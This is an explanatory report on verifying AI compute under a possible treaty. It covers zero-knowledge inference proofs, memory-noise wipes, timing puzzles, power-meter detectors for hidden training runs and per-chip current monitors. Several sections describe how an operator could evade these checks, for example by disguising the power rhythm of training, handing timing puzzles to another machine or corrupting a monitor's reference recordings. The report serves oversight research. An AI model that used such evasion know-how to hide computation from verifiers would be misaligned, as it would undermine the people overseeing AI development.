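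A rerun also needs the old parameters. One snapshot of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100 consecutive steps fill 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster. But to sample from the entire run, the verifier needs either every snapshot or an exact replay from occasional checkpoints. Exact replay doesn't show that the run happened when and where the prover claims. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, a trainer could commit to a consistent record of computations that never took place on the cluster. They therefore propose comparing the record with traffic copied by network taps.

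### Proving inference without showing the model

All these checks require a place where the verifier can rerun the work without exposing the prover's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic alternative that convinces the verifier a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a model with a given fingerprint produces a given output from a given prompt.

Roughly, the prover turns the computation into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step is right. It encodes them so that one wrong step would spoil a large share of the encoded values, and the verifier can then find an error by checking a few. Hash functions fix the values before the prover can tell which ones the verifier will examine.

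Until recently, this technique was practical only for small models because it required so much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list one system that took about an hour to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter model, and a later one that did so for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presents a much faster prototype called FlashProve and mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use.

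Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the proving work grows with the number used. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prover first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

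In Anthropic's measurements, proving with FlashProve took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The lower figure is an average over several runs, and the upper figure comes from the heaviest load Anthropic tested, at which ordinary inference is most efficient. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

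The nine-second figure is an average per request. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each took about 221 seconds. That is 111 tokens a second, including the tokens of the prompt. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that each proof verifies a single output token calculated from that context. If so, a 600-token answer would take 600 proofs, or about an hour and a half at nine seconds each.

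Proving every request would be impractical, because an operator would need 70 to 95 extra data centers for each one that served customers. If it proved only a sample of one request in a thousand, it would need about 7% to 10% more GPU time. At the speed Razzaq reports, 3,200 proofs would take about eight hours on a single H100.

FlashProve's other restrictions are harder to get around. It covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, whereas most services pick at random. It can handle only 1,024 tokens of context, less than a fifth of the average prompt in Cankaya's data. Its proofs apply to a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, so the operator would have to serve that version for the proofs to match what customers received. The prover makes the proof after the answer, so a customer can't have it in real time, though that matters less to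 an inspector who samples last month's records.

The team verified the protocol's security in Lean, a proof-checking language, but Pogorelec notes that this does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Razzaq's list of Anthropic's suggested uses includes letting regulators confirm that hardware serves inference. A proof could confirm that inference took place, but not that the hardware did nothing else, because it establishes only that a declared function, applied to a declared input, gives a declared output. The proof would be equally valid if another machine had done the calculation, and a training job on the next rack would not affect it. In the example cluster, every answer could come with a valid proof while 50,000 chip-hours remained unaccounted for. Exact re-execution reveals somewhat more about hidden work,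 because the rounding depends on the chip, the software and often the batch size, details that a zero-knowledge proof deliberately leaves out.

Proofs for training are further from practical use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of a training run by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the trainer's overhead to between 2% and 10%. The trainer would commit to intermediate values during the run and prove only the steps that an auditor picked. It would rerun each of those steps on its own GPUs, and the proof would check a sample of the operations against the earlier commitments. Unlike FlashProve, the system would prove the actual floating-point calculation.

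The 2% to 10% figure excludes the overhead of making the proofs, so it is not directly comparable with the 500,000 figure. The team has not yet tested whether the full design works at the intended scale, and it lists thirteen open problems. The first version would exclude reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Cankaya says most frontier models are now mixture-of-experts models. The team expects to need about 36 months to build a proof of concept that others could deploy.

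### Should an agreement allow only inference at first?

Since inference is much easier to check than training, an agreement could at first allow only inference on monitored chips and add training later. The alternative is to develop checks for both before the agreement takes effect.

One reason to start with inference is that chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow external one, which could carry tokens but not the parameter corrections that training jobs exchange. They think this would take only minor modifications to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

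*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues for a set of such measures, including frequent memory wipes and re-execution strict enough to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of capacity. Any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, if one exists, by the post's guess, unless AI was already speeding up research. That exception matters because rapid AI-driven research is one of the main things such agreements are meant to prevent. The 0.01% target would probably require exact checks, since it is about fifty times stricter than what Rinberg and colleagues achieved with a tolerance, if the two percentages measure the same thing.

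Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for working on how to verify training now. Every later version of a model descends from its first big training run, so verifying those versions depends largely on verifying that run. They also say the technology has to exist before negotiations begin, because governments can't choose an agreement they have no way to check.

An inference-only rule also faces a practical objection, because inference is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is ordinary inference, and the trainer then adjusts the parameters according to how well the attempts went. A cluster that passed every check on its inference could still be producing those attempts for a training job somewhere else. This is why the proposal to slow training strongly emphasizes limits on what can leave the building.

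Whether inspectors need to verify training runs depends on what the agreement forbids. If it temporarily bans all training, they only need to check the permitted inference and make sure the same chips can't do anything else. But Dean and Larsen's plan would let companies continue some capabilities research, and much of the work those companies declared would be training. Auditors with tools only for inference could not check those declarations, and a false one could hide a lot of computation.

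Zero-knowledge proofs of training may not be ready in time for a strategy of inference first and training later. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* supposes that governments might have had two years to develop verification by the end of an agreement's first year, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need three years for the proofs. Exact re-execution of training could be ready sooner, since much of the software exists, but only if the two sides can agree on a data center where both are willing to run it.

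## Can spare memory and processing time be shown to be filled?

A hidden job that re-execution misses because it takes turns with the declared work still needs memory and processor time. A verifier could try to fill the spare memory with worthless data, or the spare processor time with worthless calculations, and then confirm that nothing else fits. As with compute accounting, the verifier wouldn't need to know what the hidden job looks like.

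### Filling a memory with noise

The idea comes from work on cheap connected devices such as sensors, which malware infects easily and which often lack security hardware. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik proposed a proof of secure erasure, in which a device demonstrates that it has overwritten its whole memory, including any malware. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, analyze a simple version:

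1. The verifier generates random data as large as the device's memory and sends it over.
2. The device stores the data.
3. The verifier asks for one randomly chosen block and times the reply.
4. The verifier repeats this many times and accepts only if every reply is correct and on time.

Counting the possible memory states shows why this works. Suppose the memory holds *N* bits and the prover secretly keeps *y* of them for its own program. The other *N* − *y* bits can be in 2^(*N* − *y*) different states. However the prover compresses or rearranges the data, its answers depend only on that state, so each state can reproduce at most one of the 2^*N* fills that the verifier could have sent. The prover can therefore answer every possible question correctly for at most one fill in 2^*y*, or about one in 10³⁰ if it keeps 100 bits.

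In practice, the verifier asks for only a sample of the blocks, so a prover that holds back very little memory may go undetected. A prover that holds back a tenth of the memory can answer about nine requests in ten, so its chance of answering 71 in a row correctly is less than one in a thousand. Catching a prover that holds back 1% takes several hundred requests.

The argument depends on the verifier knowing the memory's true capacity. If the machine has memory the verifier doesn't know about, the prover can put the noise in the declared part and its own program in the rest. Some space always stays unfilled, because the erasing program can't overwrite itself.

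The prover also must not get outside help, since an accomplice could store the noise and supply the answers. Earlier protocols assumed that the device was isolated, which in practice could mean jamming its radio or putting it in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues relied on the deadline instead. In their proofs, the accomplice has unlimited memory and computing power and can even rewrite the device's memory before each question. The accomplice only has to be too far away for the device to pass on a question and get the answer back in time.

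To avoid sending so much data, the verifier can send a short seed and have the device generate the noise from it, but then a cheater could discard some of the noise and regenerate it on demand. To prevent this, Bursuc and colleagues calculate each block by hashing earlier ones, in a pattern that leaves long chains of dependencies even if a large share of the blocks is missing. A cheater who discarded blocks would have to work through a long chain to restore some of them, and would miss the deadline. The proof therefore also has to assume a limit on how many hashes the prover can compute before it must reply.

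### Results on small devices

In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers (tiny computers for appliances and sensors), with a laptop about a meter away as the verifier. They erased 2 kilobytes on two of the devices and up to 8 kilobytes on the most capable one. With the fastest hash function for each device, a full run took 1.3 to 31.1 seconds.

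No protocol was best at everything. The quickest protocol on the most capable device took 1.3 seconds, but it guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Perito and Tsudik's original protocol has no formal proof. It took less than 3 seconds on the two weaker devices and 23 seconds on the most capable one, whose more elaborate Bluetooth software slowed every message. The three protocols by Bursuc and colleagues have proofs that hold even if the device has outside help, but the protocols took 6.8 to 31.1 seconds. Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 timed questions for these three protocols, enough to guarantee the erasure of 90% of the memory with a one-in-a-thousand risk of error. A guarantee of 99% would have taken hundreds of questions, which they considered inefficient.

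These were speed tests, and the programs erased only a reserved area. The most capable device has 440 kilobytes of memory in total, so 8 kilobytes is less than 2% of it. The code for one of the hash functions took up 21 kilobytes.

### From sensors to servers

The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing the method for data centers. According to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, the firm started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. It then measured how quickly a server with Nvidia H200 chips could generate the noise, and used the results to estimate times for one compute tray (a unit of a rack) in Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

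Filling a rack's 500 terabytes with noise sent over an ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, so Amodo had the machines generate the noise from a seed, using the method of Bursuc and colleagues. This takes a lot of calculation because only blocks that are slow to recompute can count toward the fill, and producing them means computing and then discarding many intermediate blocks. Filling 130 gigabytes with one large web of dependencies would take about 2,084 hashes for every block kept, or 61 hours in total. Splitting the memory into many small webs reduced the estimated time to fill all the working memory in a GB200 tray to 43 minutes. Amodo corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

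Smaller webs are quicker to build but also quicker to recompute. Amodo assumed that a cheater would have a millisecond to answer. The server's processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, while restoring a missing block takes at least 65,536. The margin is only a factor of 1.6, so a prover that computed hashes somewhat faster could defeat the test. A shorter deadline would widen the margin.

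Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive, advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, averaged about 160 over a full write. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might help. samdorey expects a stripped-down operating system could reduce the memory that can't be wiped to less than a gigabyte. If that figure is per tray, a thousand trays would still have up to a terabyte of such memory in total, which could be useful to a hidden job if the trays could exchange data freely.

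In a data center, a server that could help the one being checked may be in the next rack. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a draft design for monitoring data centers under a treaty, examines whether timing could reveal such help. A server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server's memory over a fast network takes 1 to 2 microseconds, at least ten times as long. On a well-tuned connection, timing varies randomly by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable if the verifier's device sits directly on the server's network link.

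Amodo's one-millisecond deadline is far too long for this purpose, because a server could make hundreds of round trips to a neighboring server in that time. It could also read from its own disk, since the fastest drives respond in a few microseconds. The 43-minute wipe therefore establishes little unless all connected machines are wiped at the same time or physically disconnected, because the operator could otherwise move data to another machine before the wipe. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has yet to work out how to wipe it.

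Wiping many machines together need not take much longer than wiping one, because each can generate its own noise. Cankaya estimates tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole pod (a group of closely linked servers) and hours for its disks. But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a timing device on a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier experiments needed a probe very close to the memory, sometimes inside the same machine. Researchers still have to measure how response times vary from different points in a network and test the method against people trying to evade it.

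### Keeping the processor busy

A verifier can also test whether a chip has free processing time by giving it a calculation and timing the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should come late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests three kinds of calculation, each occupying a different part of the chip, and adds a memory test.

The first is a hash puzzle of the kind that secures some cryptocurrencies. The chip has to find an input whose hash is below a given number, which it can do only by trying many inputs. The researchers ran these puzzles on an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller chip, alone and alongside two language models. The model that took up about 2 gigabytes of the chip's memory slowed the puzzle-solving moderately, and the one that took up about 9 gigabytes slowed it more. But the time needed to solve any one puzzle depends heavily on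 luck. Even the average over the experiment's 300 puzzles is uncertain by about 6%, so a hidden job that slowed the chip by a few percent could go unnoticed.

A verifiable delay function is a long series of steps, here the repeated squaring of a very large number, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding processors therefore doesn't speed up the series. The chip returns a short proof that lets the verifier check the result quickly. Solution times varied much less than with hash puzzles. However, squaring large numbers uses the chip's general-purpose units, so this test responds mainly to jobs that compete for those units.

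AI models do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, units built to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The third test therefore has the chip multiply two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns each, which takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. To check that the chip's answer *C* equals *A* × *B* without repeating the multiplication, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers *x* and test whether *A*(*Bx*) equals *Cx*, apart from rounding. Five such checks take about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the original work. On an H100, larger language models running at the same time delayed the test more.

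The memory test places a large block of random data in the chip's fast memory. At unpredictable times, the verifier requests a hash that requires reading from all over the block. If the prover has moved the block to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the data has to come back over a slower connection. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. Each answer requires so many lookups that their small delays add up to one that is easy to measure even across an ordinary network. The researchers could still tell whether the block had been moved when they ran the test remotely, and when the chip had accessed the block shortly beforehand.

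They also ran language models of different sizes beside the block. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, didn't fit in the remaining space and pushed part of the block out of the chip's memory, which visibly delayed the answers. Smaller models fit. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 60-gigabyte block leaves about 20, enough to run the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples at two bytes per parameter. Training that model by common methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, so it would need several such chips.

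The researchers say explicitly that all four tests indicate use but don't prove it. They set no thresholds for raising an alarm and measured no detection or false-alarm rates, so a verifier can't calculate how much an on-time answer should reduce its suspicion. The competing models in the experiments were also ordinary programs, whereas a prover with something to hide could pause its job or send the puzzle elsewhere. The researchers try to make outsourcing difficult with a fingerprint based on a chip's rounding, but it identifies only the model of chip, so an idle H100 could answer for a busy one. They accept this in their setting, but it would be a serious gap in a check for hidden jobs.

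### When filling is worth the cost

A machine that is completely full of noise can't do useful work. The post *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a protocol in which the prover keeps its memory full and the verifier asks questions so close together that the chip has time only to answer them. The post calls this protocol brittle and does not establish whether it would work on an H100, where the host's processor or disk might take over some of the load. It adds that switching the chips off would be simpler, since an inspector can check whether they are using power or giving off heat.

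Filling makes more sense for idle machines that have to stay on, such as spares and servers waiting for their next job. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, idle chips were 7% of the total, based on the company's own estimate. If those chips held noise and responded to randomly timed queries about it, auditors would have independent evidence that they were idle, and the company would lose little besides electricity. A single wipe at the start of an idle period would not be enough, because the operator could load another job afterward.

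Between jobs, a wipe serves a different purpose. It can't reveal whether a hidden job was there, because a cheater can delete the job and pass. But a training run has to keep its updated parameters, and if it can't save a copy somewhere else, a wipe sends it back to the beginning. Regular wipes would then limit the size of any hidden run, even if that run had the whole cluster to itself. For the example cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilization, and with Amodo's estimates for the time a wipe takes, the trade-off looks like this:

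| Time between wipes | Working time lost, memory only | Working time lost, disks included | Largest hidden run, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 9% | 77% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 day | 3% | 50% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 13% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 3% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Wiping only the memory each day would take 3% of the cluster's time and still leave enough for a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3. Wiping the disks as well would take half the cluster's time, which no commercial operator is likely to accept. Moving the disks out of the servers would avoid most of that lost time, but the verifier would then have to control what the servers could save to them.

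Continuous puzzles are poorly suited to chips doing declared work. In ten-minute trials, they raised power use and noticeably slowed the language model running alongside them. The memory test, run at random intervals of up to two minutes, had a negligible effect on power use or the model's speed. But it permanently reserves a large part of the chip's memory, which an operator would otherwise use to serve more customers at once.

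The verifier could avoid that waste by asking about data the chip needs anyway. Cankaya suggests timed questions about whatever the prover claims to have in memory, which could include the parameters of its declared model. The more memory this data fills, the less room there is for anything else. But a working chip's memory also holds temporary data that changes with every token. Nobody has yet designed a general protocol that covers enough kinds of data while letting the chip work more or less normally.

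## What can power meters exclude?

Unlike memory fills and timed puzzles, a power meter doesn't use up memory or processing time that the operator could have sold. The verifier can clamp one around a supply cable, seal it, and read it without running anything on the prover's chips. Every operation takes some energy, so any hidden job adds to the total the meter measures.

A verifier could use power readings to work out how much computation ran, or what kind. Knowing the amount would set an upper limit on hidden computation, as compute accounting does, but it would rely on a measurement that the prover can't edit. Knowing the kind would expose training in a data center that had declared only inference, even if the size of the run were unknown.

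### Why energy doesn't translate directly into operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the largest hidden job that a power reading leaves possible. They start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws whether or not it computes, for example through leaking current and cooling. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The remaining 200 watts can power 200 trillion operations a second at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 400 trillion at half a picojoule each, and the meter shows 300 watts in both cases.

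The energy per operation varies because a chip spends most of its computing energy on switching circuits between 0 and 1, and that energy depends on how many circuits switch and at what voltage. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers involves far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit integers, and on an Nvidia A100 the choice of number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9, and fetching them from more distant memory added about 4%. The effect of voltage, a factor of about 1.5, is an estimate from physics because the chip's voltage couldn't be controlled. Across the combinations measured, the energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation.

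Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* that changing only the numbers in the matrices could change an A100's power by up to 67% on the same matrix multiplication. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the version that drew more power also ran about 4% slower, so the higher power reading accompanied slightly less computing per second.

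### Two limits on a hidden job

To derive their bound, Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work really ran, which re-execution could establish. Over a given period, the total energy is then

E = e × D + e′ × H + O

where D and H are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, e and e′ are their average energy costs, and O is the overhead energy. The verifier knows D but knows e and O only within a range. It can't raise an alarm unless E is higher than the declared work could have used at the top of both ranges. The prover has the most room if the actual values of e and O were at the bottom and each hidden operation cost as little as the hardware allows. This gives an energy cap:

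H ≤ [(highest e − lowest e) × D + (highest O − lowest O)] / lowest e′

The more work the operator declares, the higher this cap becomes, because uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses can hide other work. But declared work also leaves less of the machine free. If it uses a share *h* of the machine's capacity, at most 1 − *h* is left for hidden work. If the hidden job uses a number format that runs *g* times as fast as the declared one, the capacity cap is (1 − *h*) × *g*, in units of what the whole machine could do in the declared format. Kimpson and colleagues call the smaller of the two caps β, in the same units. If β is 0.1, the meter can't exclude a hidden job a tenth the size of the machine's full capacity.

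β can be greater than 1, as a half-idle chip shows. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Suppose its operator declares 16-bit work that fills half of each hour. In the other half hour, the chip could perform as many 8-bit operations as a full hour of 16-bit work would contain. The capacity cap is therefore 1, although half the time is already taken.

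The energy reading wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Averaged over the hour, the declared work runs at 156 trillion operations a second. In the measurements, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, so the declared work alone could draw anything from 172 to 342 watts, a range of 170. The overhead is uncertain by another 41 watts, which brings the total uncertainty to 211 watts. The lowest-energy 8-bit operations used 0.51 picojoules each, so a full hour's worth of them would add only 159 watts, well within that uncertainty.

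In the worst case, β is 1.16. This happens when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, where the two caps meet. That is an ordinary level of use, within the range that Meta reported for Llama 3.1. On a fully used chip, β is zero. However, the formula tends to overestimate β, because it counts all unused capacity as free time, including the time a chip spends waiting for data, and because it uses published peak speeds. With the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached, the worst case falls to 0.91.

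Since 1.16 is only an upper limit, Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much work a real chip could hide. They compared ten-second runs that had the same declared work and closely matched total energy. Some of the runs also contained hidden work, which reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without triggering the energy test. For a verifier with only a power meter and a check on the number format, the worst case on an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is much larger than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for in their company audits.

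### What would lower the limit

Extra information or assumptions reduce β considerably. In this table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The verifier has the meter and confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It reruns the declared work under the same operating conditions and measures the energy | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a tested language-model layer | 0.071 |
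| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work removes most of the uncertainty about how much energy each declared operation used. It works only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the prover's chip, because voltage depends on clock speed. Otherwise β stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of obtaining the clock speed is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might one day pick it up from the chip's radio emissions. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware matches the prover's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three more A100s agreed with the original to within 2% to 3%, but chips from different manufacturers might differ by 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β to about 0.54.

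The condition on hidden operations is easier to defend. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Running an 8-bit version of one layer from a trained language model on real text used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. That figure comes from only two configurations of one layer, so other useful work may use less energy. But a verifier could adopt it today without knowing the clock speed. Using 2.53 picojoules in the formula without the rerun gives a worst case of about 0.40, if the chip's voltage varies no more than it did in the experiment.

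Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly could reduce β to about 0.03.

All these results come from one model of chip, and the researchers read the energy from the chip's own counter instead of an external meter. A meter on the supply cable would also measure losses in power conversion and the power used for some of the cooling, which would widen the range of readings an honest operator could produce. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole facility, where the operator could choose how to spread the declared work among chips. As a rough estimate, the example cluster of 100,000 chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If β were 0.059 for every chip, up to 4.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations could go undetected by the meters, which is more than four times the EU's threshold and somewhat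 more than the largest Llama 3.1 model took to train.

### The rhythm of a training run

A verifier can learn more from how power rises and falls. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing at the same time and exchanging results, and their power drops during each exchange. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Serving customers doesn't produce this shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

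The detector that Kimpson and colleagues built to find this rhythm uses readings from a single meter outside the operator's control. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It cuts the readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power swings at every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It looks for a strong swing that continues from frame to frame, allowing the frequency to drift but counting large jumps against it.
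4. It raises an alarm if the best such path is stronger than all but 1% of those found in honest traces.

The detector has to follow the drift because a training run slows down and speeds up as chips overheat or network links become congested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The new detector caught all the runs with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to about a third.

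Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of concealing the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of these settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of the runs from five minutes of readings. The most effective disguise hid 73% of the five-minute traces, but combining evidence from many traces over a day caught 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

Concealment also made training less efficient. In experiments on a small language model, the most effective disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more with training settings tuned for it. Another disguise required 267% more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours. If the 93% figure held for large models, a hidden run confined to the 1% slack in the earlier example could perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations but achieve only what 1.6 × 10²⁴ normally would.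 A power meter could therefore make compute accounting more effective even when it raised no alarm. The experiments used a model with only 30 million parameters, though, and the extra computation required at frontier scale is unknown.

With a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a day without an alarm reduces the odds of a hidden run by a factor of about eight. A verifier who initially thought a hidden run was 20% likely would now consider it about 3% likely. Watching for longer may not reduce this probability much further. The evidence did not build up over time for 25 of the 200 simulated runs with the best disguise, so this test would never have caught them.

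### Runs that the rhythm test could miss

These results come from simulated traces. The training traces follow a model, based on published measurements, from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference traces themselves and have not compared them with real ones, so the false-alarm rate in particular could be quite different at a real facility.

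Detection also depends on the size of the hidden run. In the main simulations, the training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The detector still caught every run when that share was as low as 20%, the smallest tested. But the honest traces included four small training runs, each using 1.25% of the peak power, so the detector has to treat runs of that size as normal. A hidden job that fits into a 1% slack would be about that small. Meters on individual rows of racks might reveal such a job if it occupied whole rows, because it would then account for most of their power.

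Some training runs also cycle too slowly for the detector, which covers only cycles of up to about 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the length of a training cycle at one to ten seconds. In a power trace that Jensen and colleagues used for their tests, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames.

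Smoothing equipment is harder to deal with, because honest operators have good reasons to install it. Large power swings can damage generators and transformers, and some grid operators have refused to connect new data centers because of them. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that uses batteries beside the rack to spread a sudden 80% drop in the rack's power over tens of seconds. A meter on the grid side would then show little of the regular power swings that training causes. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the batteries and the chips, or metering the batteries themselves, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

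Moving the meter wouldn't help if software evened out the chips' own consumption. Jensen and colleagues describe one such method, in which software gives the chips extra work whenever their power falls below a target, smoothing some of the dips but wasting energy. In the simulations, filling in the dips never hid a run from the detector, but confirming this would require a test at a facility that uses such software.

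The detector can also raise false alarms, because it responds to a regular rhythm rather than to training itself. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that trained no model, including inference requests sent at regular intervals and the cycling of a power controller. Three more complex detectors, which combined several measures of rhythm or shape, classified all five as training in at least 97% of traces. An operator whose chips produced such a rhythm would need another way to show that it was harmless.

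### Measuring the current of a single chip

A probe on an individual chip provides much more detail than a meter at the facility's entrance. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other workloads, five seconds at a time. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples) distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026),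 in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, achieved similar accuracy without a probe, but they had to trust the chip's own counters.

These classifiers learn to recognize training from examples, so they may miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* needs no examples of training because it learns the declared work and looks for departures from it. Its reference was a set of recordings of an H200 reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The monitor scores each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it is compared with the reference, and raises an alarm when the scores for three of five consecutive, overlapping stretches exceed a threshold.

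The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings, all with a model of 168 million parameters. On the test day, the chip alternated between declared inference and training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, typically within 3 seconds of the first training step. In 47 episodes, an alarm was already active when the training started, but these counted as caught because alarms were rare between episodes. The monitor would therefore catch the jobs that re-execution misses when they take turns with declared work.

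It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The chip was serving for less than half an hour, which is too short to show that false alarms are rare during serving. The data are consistent with as many as 6.3 false alarms per hour of serving.

The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recordings. When the researcher left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice that immediately, but the more dangerous failures were silent. In one, the researcher used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the data from which the monitor learned what declared work looks like. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. An honest mistake in preparing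 the recordings could have this effect, and so could an operator who ran training while the verifier was recording. A small share of training was enough.

The verifier can look for a silent failure by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all such training, whereas the one that had missed every episode flagged 0.17% of it. But a less severely corrupted monitor could still flag ordinary training and miss training that ran alongside inference, so the test has to use a workload as hard to detect as the one the verifier fears. The verifier also has to be sure that nothing undeclared runs during the reference recordings. This is the same problem that the monitor is supposed to solve, but on a smaller scale, since inspectors can supervise a few hours of recording more closely than months of operation.

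The recordings would also need to be updated regularly. When a monitor used a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of serving on other days. An operator with many models would have to provide recordings of every declared workload, and nobody has tested how well one monitor could cover them all.

### False alarms from 100,000 chips

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same rate, and the alarms were independent, there would be over 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took an inspector half an hour to investigate, about 5,700 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. At the upper limit for chips serving customers, the cluster could produce 630,000 false alarms an hour. To bring the total down to one a day, each monitor would have to average about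 274 years between false alarms.

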